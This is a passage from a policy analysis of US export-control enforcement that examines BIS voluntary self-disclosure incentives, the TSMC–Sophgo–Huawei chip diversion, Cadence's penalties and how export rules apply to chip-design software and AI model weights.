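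A firm's voluntary disclosure to BIS needs the authorisation of its senior management, but a senior manager may have personal reasons not to want a customer investigated. BIS should let a board committee or an independent director authorise a disclosure instead.

### TSMC's notice about Huawei

The best-known voluntary report about diverted AI chips came from TSMC. It had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but in October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US Commerce Department.

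The design matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

BIS also issued the Due Diligence Rule that month, which requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) attributes the change to public requests for more guidance on due diligence. The Sophgo affair was probably a larger reason, given the timing and how closely the rule fits the problem. In November 2026 BIS removed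 some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence, which makes it harder to repeat the scheme through a designer in Singapore or Malaysia.

TSMC itself came under investigation. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, based on a maximum penalty of twice the value of the transactions. No settlement appears to be public as of early December 2026.

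Under the current penalty guidelines, TSMC's penalty depends heavily on how BIS classifies the case. A maximum of $1 billion implies sales of about $500 million. If BIS accepts the notice as a voluntary disclosure and considers the case ordinary, the base penalty is at most $250 million. If it considers the case egregious, the base penalty is at most $500 million with credit for disclosure and $1 billion without. TSMC had little choice about reporting once TechInsights knew, but other chipmakers will look at the outcome before they report something that nobody else has found. When BIS closes the case, it should state whether TSMC received credit for its notice and how much.

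Reporting was probably still the right decision. TechInsights' findings became public within weeks, and if TSMC had stayed silent until then, BIS would have had a reason to treat that silence as an aggravating factor. The notice also gave the government an early lead to Sophgo. But it could not recover the chips Huawei already had, which outside analysts estimate at two million or more.

### A duty to report diversion

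The Chip Security Act would make some of these reports compulsory. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export advanced chips to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip had been diverted. This includes information that the chip is not at its declared location, that another user has it, or that somebody has tampered with it. Congress had yet to vote on the annual defence bill that contains the act, and the final wording may differ from the original.

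A duty to report gives even an innocent company a financial reason to come forward. Suppose a chipmaker earns $10 million from a reseller and then learns that the reseller has been diverting its chips. The chipmaker would lose that customer by reporting, so it reports if the expected penalty for silence exceeds $10 million. If BIS has a one-in-ten chance of finding out that the chipmaker knew, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. If the chipmaker's own location records raise that chance to eight in ten, the penalty only has to exceed $12.5 million.

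The duty therefore depends on the location checks the same bill would require. Without them, a chipmaker could avoid the duty by not collecting information.

The Due Diligence Rule already requires factories to file quarterly reports on chip designers that have only provisional, "authorised" status, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Since April 2026, a designer loses that status 180 days after it applies for full approval. A factory can file these routine reports without accusing anybody, and BIS can compare them over time. But a report on a dishonest designer may contain only what the designer told the factory. A duty to report triggered by credible information is more useful in that case, because it applies when the factory finds out that the designer lied.

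If the law requires companies to report "credible information" without defining it, cautious companies will send every rumour to BIS, which is already short of staff and will have to read them all. Congress should give examples of what counts, such as a chip that sends a response from the wrong country or a server that a firm other than its buyer sends in for repair.

Congress should also make clear that a company that reports a diversion under the reporting duty can still get credit for disclosing its own part in it. Otherwise, a server maker whose employee helped the smuggler would have to report evidence against itself and get no reduction in its penalty for doing so.

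Location checks would also miss remote access. A chip in a Singapore data centre will show up in Singapore whether its user is a local hospital or a Chinese AI company, and the chipmaker may not know which. BIS needs reports from operators to find out. It could require each data centre that receives chips under a licence to list every tenant above the threshold once a quarter, with the tenant's ultimate parent and the computing power it used. BIS could then compare the lists with tenants' accounts and tips from staff. An operator that left out a tenant would be making a false statement as well as breaking the licence.

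## Applying the rules to chip-design software and AI models

Inspectors can visit a data centre, but a software file can leave a company in minutes without a customs declaration, and nothing appears to be missing because the company keeps its own copy. Under the EAR, showing controlled source code or technical information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, even if the file never crosses a border.

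### How copying changes detection and repair

Copying makes violations harder to detect, which calls for a larger penalty discount for self-disclosure. It also makes a late report less useful, because recovering one copy doesn't rule out the existence of others.

Software sellers often keep some control after the sale. Chip-design programs usually need either a licence key (a code that unlocks the software for a set period) or a connection to a licence server that checks whether the user is authorised. The seller can withhold the next key, and its logs may show which account downloaded which file, and when.

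| What the user has | Evidence the seller may hold | What cutting off access achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Design hardware | Delivery and repair records | Ends servicing, but the machine stays |
| Software that needs new keys | Download, key and support logs | Software stops working when the key expires |
| Ready-made chip designs | Download logs | Ends updates only |
| An AI model on the developer's servers | Account and usage records | Ends use at once |
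| A copy of an AI model | Network logs | Nothing, for the copy already taken |

A seller with good logs is easier to convict once BIS investigates, so it has a reason to report violations before that happens. But a seller that knows this may prefer not to keep logs, much as the companies in Arlen and Kraakman's analysis prefer not to audit.

### What Cadence sold

Cadence's customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which China's Central Military Commission oversees. BIS put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons simulations. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university until September 2020 under the customer name Central South CAD Center (CSCC).

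The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 exports to the university, worth $45.3 million. (The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* counts at least 59.)

| Exports | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware sales | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Hardware loans, with some software | 22 | $9.9 million |
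| Chip designs and related technology | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Software sales | 17 | $2.6 million |

About 70 per cent of the value was in physical machines, which Cadence's technicians installed and repaired on a military campus. The case is therefore weaker evidence about how easily BIS can detect a pure software sale.

Three other companies, the Russian chipmaker Mikron, Huawei and SMIC, downloaded Cadence software after BIS had listed them. Cadence had procedures for ending business with listed customers, but gaps in its systems left their download access open. Huawei's downloads went on for nearly two years. SMIC's ran from April to December 2021, after BIS had subpoenaed Cadence over the university. The three companies did not receive the keys for most of what they downloaded, which limited the damage.

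### What Cadence's staff knew

On the day BIS listed the university, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to it would need export licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) also describes a salesperson emailing software licence keys to university addresses. Commissions that may have come from this customer made up almost half of the salesperson's pay in 2020.

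Some managers outside China had warning signs too. A vice-president for the region told a colleague in 2016 that CSCC made China's TianHe supercomputer. In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing" about the company in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence extended credit anyway and exported another $15.6 million, just over a third of the total. Cadence had only one export control officer until 2019.

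BIS's 2020 rule on military users finally prompted a proper review. Compliance staff found the university's email addresses in Cadence's customer records, and Cadence stopped selling to CSCC in September. It then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with CSCC. Phytium was legally separate and promised not to support military products, but one Cadence employee described the two as "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and designs to Phytium until about February 2021 and suspended business with it in March, about a week before BIS listed Phytium.

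A sales director said the customer had placed almost $20 million of orders that year. When staff discussed recovering the loaned machines, one vice-president wrote that the first priority was to keep the customer happy. A company deciding whether to disclose a violation has to weigh the reduced penalty against revenue of that size.

### What Cadence paid, and for what credit

Cadence received no disclosure credit from prosecutors because it did not disclose the violations to them voluntarily and in time. Its legal team had found the link to the university about five months before BIS's subpoena arrived in February 2021. If Cadence had sent BIS a first notice during those months, the disclosure would probably have counted as voluntary, unless an agency had already opened an inquiry.

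After the subpoena, Cadence investigated, handed over records, arranged interviews and agreed to pause the limitation period. Prosecutors took 20 per cent off the maximum fine for this cooperation and for its improved compliance programme. They withheld full cooperation credit because Cadence had not, on its own initiative, obtained some employees' messages or arranged interviews with some staff in China.

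In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, serve three years' probation and settle with BIS.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million |
| Forfeiture | $45.3 million |
| BIS penalty | $95.3 million |
| Credit between the agencies | −$72.5 million |
| Total paid | $140.6 million |

The 20 per cent discount may have saved Cadence nothing. It cut the criminal fine from $90.6 million to $72.5 million, but after the credits the two fines together came to $95.3 million, the same as the BIS penalty alone. If the agencies had applied credits in the same way to an undiscounted fine, the total could have been the same. A discount for cooperation is a weak incentive if the company ends up paying the difference to another agency.

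Disclosure would have been worth more to Cadence. Under the limits in BIS's charging letter, the listed violations carried a statutory maximum of at least $100 million, so BIS charged close to the maximum. Disclosure would have capped the base penalty for an egregious case at half that, about $50 million. If the agencies had still shared the fines and taken the same forfeiture, Cadence would have paid about $95 million. On money alone, disclosure would then have made sense only if Cadence thought the government was at least 68 per cent likely to find out. The better reason to disclose was the chance of avoiding a conviction, which Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* calls part of "the most severe possible outcome in corporate prosecutions".

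Fenwick's lawyers also read the case as a sign that both agencies will severely punish companies that don't disclose violations. Cadence paid about three times the value of its exports, while Bosch, which disclosed, paid BIS a penalty of about half the $72 million in sales at issue (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Disclosure explains only part of that gap, because Cadence, unlike Bosch, admitted wilful violations.

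### The short life of category 4E091

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help, and can often retrain it to remove safeguards.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for model weights, 4E091. It excluded published weights and would have covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would take about two months to do that many. Exporting the covered weights to most of the world would have required a licence, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries.

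BIS never enforced the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed 4E091 along with other provisions on 19 November 2026. In the removal notice, BIS named "algorithmic theft" among the things foreign adversaries could do with advanced AI. As with chips, a developer that relied on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule would have a strong defence for transfers made before the removal.

### What the remaining rules cover

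Without 4E091, the general export rules still apply to weights.

| What the developer provides | Likely position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published weights | Outside the EAR if anyone may obtain and pass them on freely |
| Closed weights | Usually no licence, except for embargoed countries, listed parties and certain weapons or military-intelligence uses |
| Controlled chip technology | Depends on the technology's own category, the recipient and the use |
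| Technical help from Americans | Licence needed for certain weapons and military-intelligence work, even if the help uses only public information |

If closed model weights now fall under EAR99, the catch-all for items that are subject to the EAR but not specifically listed, a developer could generally send its best model to an unlisted Chinese company for ordinary commercial use without a licence. It would then have no violation to disclose. Sending the same file to Huawei would be a violation, because the recipient and the use would now matter far more than how powerful the model is.

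Releasing a model's weights only to approved researchers might not count as publishing them, because the recipients can't pass them on. Letting customers query a model over the internet is a separate case, since the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### A theft report is not a confession

If an outside hacker copies a developer's weights, the developer is a victim, and it would be odd to treat the theft as the developer's own export. The EAR do not appear to impose a general duty to report such a theft, though contracts, securities law or other security rules may.

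Liability is harder to determine when an insider leaks model weights. Companies are generally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. A salesperson who sends weights to a listed customer to win a contract can therefore make the developer liable, while an engineer who steals them to start a rival company usually does not. In the first days after a leak, the developer may not know which of these happened.

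Voluntary disclosure works badly when a copy of software or a model leaves a developer without authorisation, because it requires the developer to describe its own violation. A cautious lawyer might delay calling the FBI for fear that the call will be taken as an admission. BIS and the Justice Department should accept a single early notice that says only that a copy has left. If the facts point to theft, the notice should carry no penalty. If an employee turns out to have made an illegal export, the notice should count as a timely first disclosure to both agencies.

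The developer should lose this protection if it called the transfer a theft when it knew the transfer was deliberate, but not merely because its security was poor. A company that bears little of the harm from a stolen model may spend too little on protecting it, but a security standard can address that without discouraging reports.

### Disclosure terms that suit software

The 180 days that BIS allows for a full account are reasonable for software, since investigators may have years of downloads to sort through. The first notice should come much sooner. If a prohibited user still has access, a company should receive full credit only if it gives notice within three days of finding credible evidence. The notice could be one paragraph, and BIS should not penalize the company for a mistaken one.

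Cutting off the user will normally be the right first step, but it warns them. Investigators may prefer to watch an account for a week to learn who is behind it. The company can't safely agree to this on its own, because continuing to supply the user could be another violation. BIS would need an official on call who could give written permission within hours.

Companies should keep access logs for the full five-year limitation period. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days could have reconstructed only the last three months of Huawei's downloads. The logs should also be stored outside the customer's country, since local law may block their transfer to investigators. The plea agreement requires Cadence to have policies for preserving messages on apps that delete them, which is a sensible model. If keeping logs is optional, companies that keep them will mainly be collecting evidence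 against themselves, so BIS should make keeping logs a condition of the full discount and of any licence for sensitive software.

The law already requires a company to stop supplying a prohibited user, so any extra credit should reward how quickly and thoroughly it does so. To be thorough, the company should cut off every account it can link to the user. Cadence would have earned no extra credit for dropping CSCC under that test, because it moved the contracts to Phytium.

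The credit also has to offset the business a company loses by reporting. If reporting means losing a contract with $2 million in remaining profit, and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the formula for repair costs implies that the penalty should be $1.8 million lower. This larger credit is worth offering when withholding a key will disable the software. It makes little sense for copied model weights, where the credit should depend on how quickly the developer reports which model was taken, how it was taken and whether the intruder still has access.

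A percentage discount on the penalty may matter little if nobody paid for the copy. The statutory maximum for a single violation is then $374,474, and halving it saves less than a serious investigation costs. BIS could raise the maximum by counting every download as a separate violation or by estimating what a licensed copy would have cost. In the Cadence case, it valued the loaned machines at market price but gave no value for the downloads by Mikron, Huawei and SMIC, and it charged one violation per company. A developer deciding whether to report a leaked model can't tell which method BIS would use, and the difference could be hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS should publish its method before the first case involving a leaked model.

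## Judging whether the incentives work

BIS changed its disclosure terms several times between 2022 and 2024, but there is little public evidence of whether firms responded. That evidence consists mainly of a few percentages from BIS officials and the settlements in which BIS imposed a penalty.

### What BIS has counted

BIS introduced its fast track for minor violations in June 2022. By April 2023 it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to a memorandum reported by Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The fast track was meant to save time, and BIS said it wanted more reports of significant violations, not minor ones, so the lack of change does not necessarily mean the fast track failed.

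BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reports nearly 30 per cent more significant disclosures, and nearly 20 per cent more industry tips that produced actionable leads, in the twelve months after its new policies than in the twelve months before. BIS had announced those policies in stages since 2022, and the release does not give the date that separates the two periods. Eight months earlier, the head of enforcement had said that serious disclosures rose 80 per cent during 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024). Both figures could be right for different periods, but then the measured increase depends heavily on which months BIS compares.

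BIS reported the increase but not the number of disclosures behind it. A rise from 10 disclosures to 13 could easily be chance, while a rise from 200 to 260 probably would not be.

BIS used to release more data on disclosures. Figures from a BIS official, reproduced by Export Law Blog, show 78 disclosures in 2004, 148 in 2005 and 141 in 2006. Disclosures nearly doubled just after BIS began giving them "great weight" in setting penalties, a practice that dates from 2004 according to FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS*. This fits the theory that a bigger discount brings in more reports, but a single earlier year is a weak baseline.

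### Why more reports can mean several things

The number of reports depends on both how many violations firms commit and how willing they are to report them. For example, if firms commit 1,000 violations and report a tenth of them, they file 100 reports.

| What happens | Violations | Share reported | Reports | Unreported violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
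| Firms report more often | 1,000 | 13% | 130 | 870 |
| Firms commit more violations | 1,300 | 10% | 130 | 1,170 |
| Firms commit fewer and report more often | 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |

Two very different outcomes produce the same 30 per cent rise in disclosures, and the best outcome produces no rise. So the number of disclosures doesn't prove that the 2022 fast track failed because the count stayed flat, or that the next policies worked because it later increased.

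More violations plausibly explain at least part of the increase. The United States imposed sweeping controls on Russia in 2022 and on Chinese chipmaking later that year, and a company could break the new rules by carrying on as before. This can happen quickly, as it did at the camera maker Teledyne FLIR. In June 2024 BIS began adding addresses without company names to the Entity List, to catch shell companies that kept changing their names. Teledyne asked its screening vendor whether the software covered the new entries, and the vendor said it was working on it. By December the company had sent eight shipments to one of the addresses, in Hong Kong, all of which it later disclosed.

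Even if firms did become more willing to report, it would be hard to say why. BIS announced in a memorandum that it would count deliberate nondisclosure against a firm. The next day it announced a record $300 million penalty against the hard-drive maker Seagate, which had not disclosed its sales to Huawei. Lawyers who told clients about the memorandum probably mentioned Seagate too. In January 2024 BIS also said it no longer expected a five-year review of past transactions in every case, which made disclosure less work regardless of any penalty reduction.

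The way BIS counts disclosures may also have changed. A firm that bundles ten minor errors into a quarterly report files one disclosure instead of ten. BIS also decides which disclosures are significant. Don Pearce, a former BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily that agents used to get the same credit for closing a case with a warning letter as for a criminal conviction. BIS changed that in 2023 to steer agents towards serious cases. The change may also have affected which reports they treated as serious.

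### What firms paid

Settlements offer a more direct test, since a firm that discloses should pay less than a similar firm that doesn't. The figures below come from BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* and *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*. Those for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the electronics company Integra come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that both had disclosed.

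| Company | Transaction value | Penalty | Penalty ÷ value | Share of statutory maximum | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.00 | 100% | None mentioned in the order |
| Seagate | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | 14% or less | No |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 | 26% | Yes |
| Integra | $6.68 million | $3.3 million ($1.5 million suspended) | 0.49 | Below 10% | Yes |
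| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 0.03 | 1.5% or less | Yes |
| Teledyne FLIR | No total in the order | $1 million | – | 14% or less | Yes |

Among the companies with known sales, the three that disclosed paid an average of 35 per cent of the transaction value, compared with 114 per cent for the two that did not. The gap depends entirely on Applied Materials. Seagate, the only other company in this comparison that did not disclose, paid a smaller share of its sales than Exyte or Integra. Cadence and Bosch fit the expected pattern better, but disclosure was not the only difference between them.

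The Exyte case worries lawyers most. Exyte is a German engineering company whose Chinese subsidiary arranged for local suppliers to deliver flowmeters, pressure sensors and similar parts to a factory belonging to the chipmaker SMIC, which was on the Entity List. The parts were controlled only because of the customer, and they stayed in China during these sales. According to BIS, the subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realise that US rules applied to a delivery from one Chinese company to another. Exyte investigated the sales and disclosed them.

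Lawyers have interpreted the Exyte penalty differently. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, treats it as evidence that disclosure still earns meaningful credit, because the maximum was more than $5 million. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) puts the maximum at $5,700,060 and agrees that disclosure probably helped, but stresses that BIS fined Exyte despite its cooperation.

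For an honest mistake, the penalty should be compared with what BIS would have charged without disclosure, not with the maximum. In an ordinary disclosed case, the base penalty is at most half the transaction value. For Exyte, half was $1,425,015, but the company paid about $75,000 more, so BIS must have either increased the penalty for aggravating factors or treated the case as egregious. BIS did not explain which in its order. Disclosure saved Exyte 47 per cent if BIS would otherwise have charged the full transaction value, but nothing if it would have charged $1.5 million anyway.

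Applied Materials also misunderstood the rules, according to BIS, yet it paid the maximum penalty. Disclosure can't fully explain the difference between the two cases. In September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials a letter saying that many sales to SMIC needed a licence. The next day a manager wrote that "we need to go into hyper drive" on the plan to finish the machines in South Korea. The company also applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC between 2020 and 2022, so it knew the restrictions well.

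Even the maximum penalty may have been small compared with the business at stake. Applied Materials had estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, and the penalty was about a quarter of that. Much of that business was lawful or could be licensed, so the estimate doesn't measure what the violations earned, but it suggests why a company might accept a doubtful legal theory if it helped keep the customer.

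### Problems with comparing penalties

Dividing the penalty by the value of the goods can mislead when shipments are small. BIS fined the machine-tool maker Haas Automation $1.5 million over parts worth $29,254, or 51 times their value. But Haas faced 42 charges, each with a maximum penalty of $374,474 however cheap the part, so its fine was about a tenth of the combined maximum. By contrast, Hallewell Ventures paid $374,474 for sending Russia a Bombardier business jet of a type that sells for tens of millions of dollars.

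A penalty's share of the maximum is also unreliable, because BIS decides how many violations to charge. According to Export Law Blog, Mark Menefee, a former director of BIS's enforcement office, wrote in 2006 that BIS had long charged several violations for a single transaction. Extra charges can raise the maximum for the same conduct, which makes any given penalty look like a bigger discount.

Some penalties are also never paid. In April 2026 BIS announced a $1.7 million penalty against Coastal, a Californian manufacturer, over $400,088 of cleaning brushes sold to SMIC companies. Coastal had either lacked formal compliance procedures or been unaware that it needed a licence, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports that BIS suspended the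 penalty. A researcher who used only the headline figure would miss the suspension and record a penalty of more than four times the sales.

Teledyne FLIR's $1 million settlement is harder still to compare. It combined undervalued camera parts, missing records, the Hong Kong shipments and one charge of evasion. In the evasion charge, BIS said FLIR and a Chinese drone maker had agreed on a fee partly to push the American share of a camera's value below 25 per cent, the level above which US rules applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) describes all 19 violations as self-disclosed. The fixed-dollar maximum for 19 charges is about $7.1 million, so Teledyne FLIR paid at most 14 per cent of the legal maximum. That looks generous for a case that included evasion, though nobody can tell how much of the reduction was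 for disclosure.

The case also shows how long results can take. FLIR discovered the valuation problem in 2018, and BIS settled the matter in February 2026. Many disclosures made under the 2024 rule may still be years from a final penalty. In the meantime, FLIR settled a separate disclosed case for $307,922 over misrepresentations to BIS and other agencies (BIS (2021)). Repeated disclosures by one company may reflect good auditing, poor compliance, or both.

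### Missing cases and milder violations

Most disclosures never lead to a published settlement. According to the archived BIS page *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases*, 97 per cent of the disclosures the agency received and resolved in fiscal year 2005 ended in a finding of no violation or a warning letter. For 2006 the figure was 100 per cent. Pearce said in 2024 that the vast majority still ended in warning letters.

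Leaving out cases closed without a penalty makes disclosure look much more expensive than it is. Suppose 100 firms disclose similar violations, BIS closes 97 cases without a penalty, and the other three firms pay half the transaction value. The average penalty in the published cases is 50 per cent of the transaction value, but the average across all 100 firms is 1.5 per cent.

The old percentages are also incomplete, because they cover only cases that BIS had finished. When BIS released the figures reproduced by Export Law Blog, it had resolved 63 of the 78 disclosures from 2004 but only 47 of the 141 from 2006. Eight of the 2004 cases had ended in administrative sanctions, and none of the 2006 cases had. Easy cases close first, so the lack of sanctions for 2006 may mostly reflect how recent the disclosures were.

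Another bias makes disclosure look more rewarding than it is. Firms may be more willing to report mild violations, which would attract small penalties anyway. Suppose BIS gives no discount for disclosure and always fines firms 20 per cent of the transaction value for a mild violation and 100 per cent for a serious one. If 90 per cent of disclosed cases are mild, compared with 40 per cent of the cases BIS discovers on its own, the average penalty is 28 per cent for disclosed cases and 68 per cent for the rest. Disclosure would appear to cut penalties by more than half even though it had no effect on them.

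These two biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. A fair test would compare firms with similar violations, including those that received only a letter.

### Evidence from pollution and price-fixing

Researchers in other fields have had better data. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's penalty discounts for self-reporting. They compared facilities that had disclosed with similar facilities that had not, before and after the disclosures. Those that disclosed and committed to policing themselves later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections away from them, which the results suggest was justified.

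This is much stronger evidence than a count of reports, because it covers what companies did afterwards. But some other change could still have caused both the disclosure and the improvement. A plant that has just hired a good environmental manager is likely to find old violations and stop committing new ones, with or without a penalty discount.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that immunity from prosecution for disclosed violations made facilities more likely to disclose. Facilities were also more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure. This second finding agrees with the US offshore account programmes, where people came forward when they had reason to think they would be found, and it suggests that BIS should look for more disclosures among firms it has recently checked.

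Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* finds that most of what companies reported under the environmental policy was relatively minor. If the same is true of exporters, it would be risky for BIS to copy the environmental regulators and inspect disclosing firms less, because a firm could report a few harmless paperwork errors each year to look trustworthy. BIS can guard against this by continuing to choose some of its checks at random.

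The best-known evidence on deterrence comes from cartels. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing leniency to the first cartel member that confessed before an investigation. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, reasoned that if this worked, cartel discoveries would jump at first, as existing cartels confessed, and then fall below their old level because fewer new ones formed. He found a pattern consistent with this in two decades of federal cartel cases. He estimated that leniency cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent and raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent.

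Nobody can observe how many cartels form in secret, so these estimates depend on the model. They are also based on one policy change in one country. The pressure to confess first is probably weaker among exporters than among cartel members, so the effect is unlikely to be the same size in export control.

The method applies better here. The 30 per cent rise that BIS reported would be the first half of Miller's pattern, and the second would be a later fall in violations, including those that BIS finds without a disclosure. Seeing that fall would take several years of fairly stable rules, and chip controls have changed almost every year since 2022. BIS could instead follow a product whose rules have hardly changed, such as an old category of machine tool.

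### Higher penalties and less outreach

Administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, according to BIS's annual report. The change owes almost everything to one company. The report lists ten settlements with fines for the 2025 fiscal year, and they add up to exactly the $108,070,105 that BIS gives as that year's total. Cadence accounts for 88 per cent of it, and the other nine together come to $12.8 million. (BIS also gives $108 million as the figure for the calendar year, although $4.4 million of the fiscal-year total dates from late 2024.)

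The same is true of 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that administrative penalties had already doubled from the year before, according to Torres Trade Law. Applied Materials' penalty alone was 2.3 times the 2025 total, and BIS (2026) called it its second-highest penalty ever. Two very large cases may well frighten other big companies, but they don't show that BIS is punishing the typical violator more severely.

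Officials have also defended enforcement by citing the money it brings in. In testimony released by the U.S. Department of Commerce, David Peters told Congress that BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in funding in fiscal year 2025 and generated $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. That total is a poor measure of success because it would be zero if every exporter obeyed the law.

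Exporters seem to be getting less help. CSIS reports that government training and outreach have slowed, and Miller & Chevalier found that BIS was engaging less with the public. BIS did answer 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15 per cent more than the year before, but that may only mean that exporters are more confused. Peters said that new funding would pay for more outreach.

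Outreach matters because several violations that BIS penalised in early 2026 involved misreadings that clearer guidance might have prevented. Exyte did not know that the rules covered deliveries within China, Applied Materials used a test from customs law, and FLIR left lenses out when it valued its cameras. Other companies can learn the correct reading from a fine, but only after the fined company has shipped the goods. If outreach keeps shrinking, honest mistakes and disclosures could both rise, and BIS might take the extra disclosures as a sign of success.

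Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if BIS penalises voluntary disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to resolve problems internally instead of disclosing them. Its lawyers describe the Exyte case as unusual but not unprecedented, since BIS had fined GlobalFoundries and Integra under the previous administration.

How much this matters depends on how often BIS does it. Suppose the violation in the $10 million shipment was an honest mistake. Counting only fines, a firm that stayed silent would pay $10 million if caught, while a firm that disclosed it would pay either nothing or $5 million.

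| Share of disclosing firms that BIS fines | Average fine after disclosure | Chance of detection at which disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $150,000 | 1.5% |
| 10% | $500,000 | 5% |
| 30% | $1.5 million | 15% |
| 100% | $5 million | 50% |

If BIS fines 3 per cent of disclosing firms, nearly every firm should report. At 30 per cent, many would be better off staying silent. BIS could offset this by raising the penalties for silence. If a silent firm expected to pay $20 million, as it might after seeing Applied Materials' maximum penalty, the threshold in the third row would fall to 7.5 per cent. Without knowing what share of disclosing firms BIS fines, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the penalties for silence encourage disclosure more than those fines discourage it.

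A law firm may overestimate the share of self-disclosing companies that are penalized, because it reads about cases like Exyte but never hears about the companies that got a warning letter. BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025. It could reassure exporters with little effort by announcing how many of them went to firms that had disclosed.

### The data BIS should publish

BIS already holds most of the information needed to judge its own policy. It should publish this information every year, grouped by the year firms disclosed, and update each group until all its cases are closed. That would solve the problem with the 2006 figures.

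| What to publish | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Disclosures received each quarter, minor and significant, with the number of violations in each | Are firms reporting more, or only bundling differently? |
| Outcomes, including warning letters and referrals to prosecutors | How often does disclosure lead to a penalty? |
| The same details for violations that BIS found by other means | Do disclosing firms pay less for similar conduct? |
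| Dates of the violation, its discovery, the first notice and the outcome | Are firms finding and reporting violations sooner? |
| Later violations by firms that disclosed | Does disclosure lead to better compliance? |
| Results of randomly chosen checks | How many violations does nobody report? |

Firms will worry about being identified, especially in an industry with only three or four exporters. BIS can report transaction values in broad bands and merge any group with fewer than, say, five cases. It should also keep its definition of "significant" fixed, or recalculate the figures for earlier years when it changes the definition.

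Random checks are the most valuable item and the most expensive. Suppose BIS audits 1,000 exporters chosen at random and finds that 50 had committed a violation, of which ten had already disclosed it. The share of violators who disclosed is then about 20 per cent, give or take 11 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent, BIS would need about 80 violators in each period, which means 1,600 audits per period if one exporter in twenty has broken a rule. Detecting a rise from 20 to 26 per cent, the size of the increase BIS reported in 2024, would take about 15,000 audits in each period.

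Random audits of exporters could show whether firms report a tenth or half of their violations, but not whether the latest policy change moved that share by a few points. Detecting so small a change would take more audits than BIS can carry out. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, and those examine foreign buyers rather than exporters' records.

To judge smaller changes, BIS could compare firms that a rule affects more with firms it affects less. The September 2024 rule, for example, cut the discount for disclosing small ordinary violations but not large ones. If fines drive disclosure, reports about small shipments should have fallen relative to reports about large ones. BIS could leave out chips so that new chip controls complicate the comparison less.

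Old records could also help. In 2007 the maximum civil penalty rose from $11,000 per violation to $250,000 or twice the transaction value, whichever was greater. BIS could publish the number of disclosures it received each month in the two years before and the two years after the increase. By now it would have no open cases from that period to protect.

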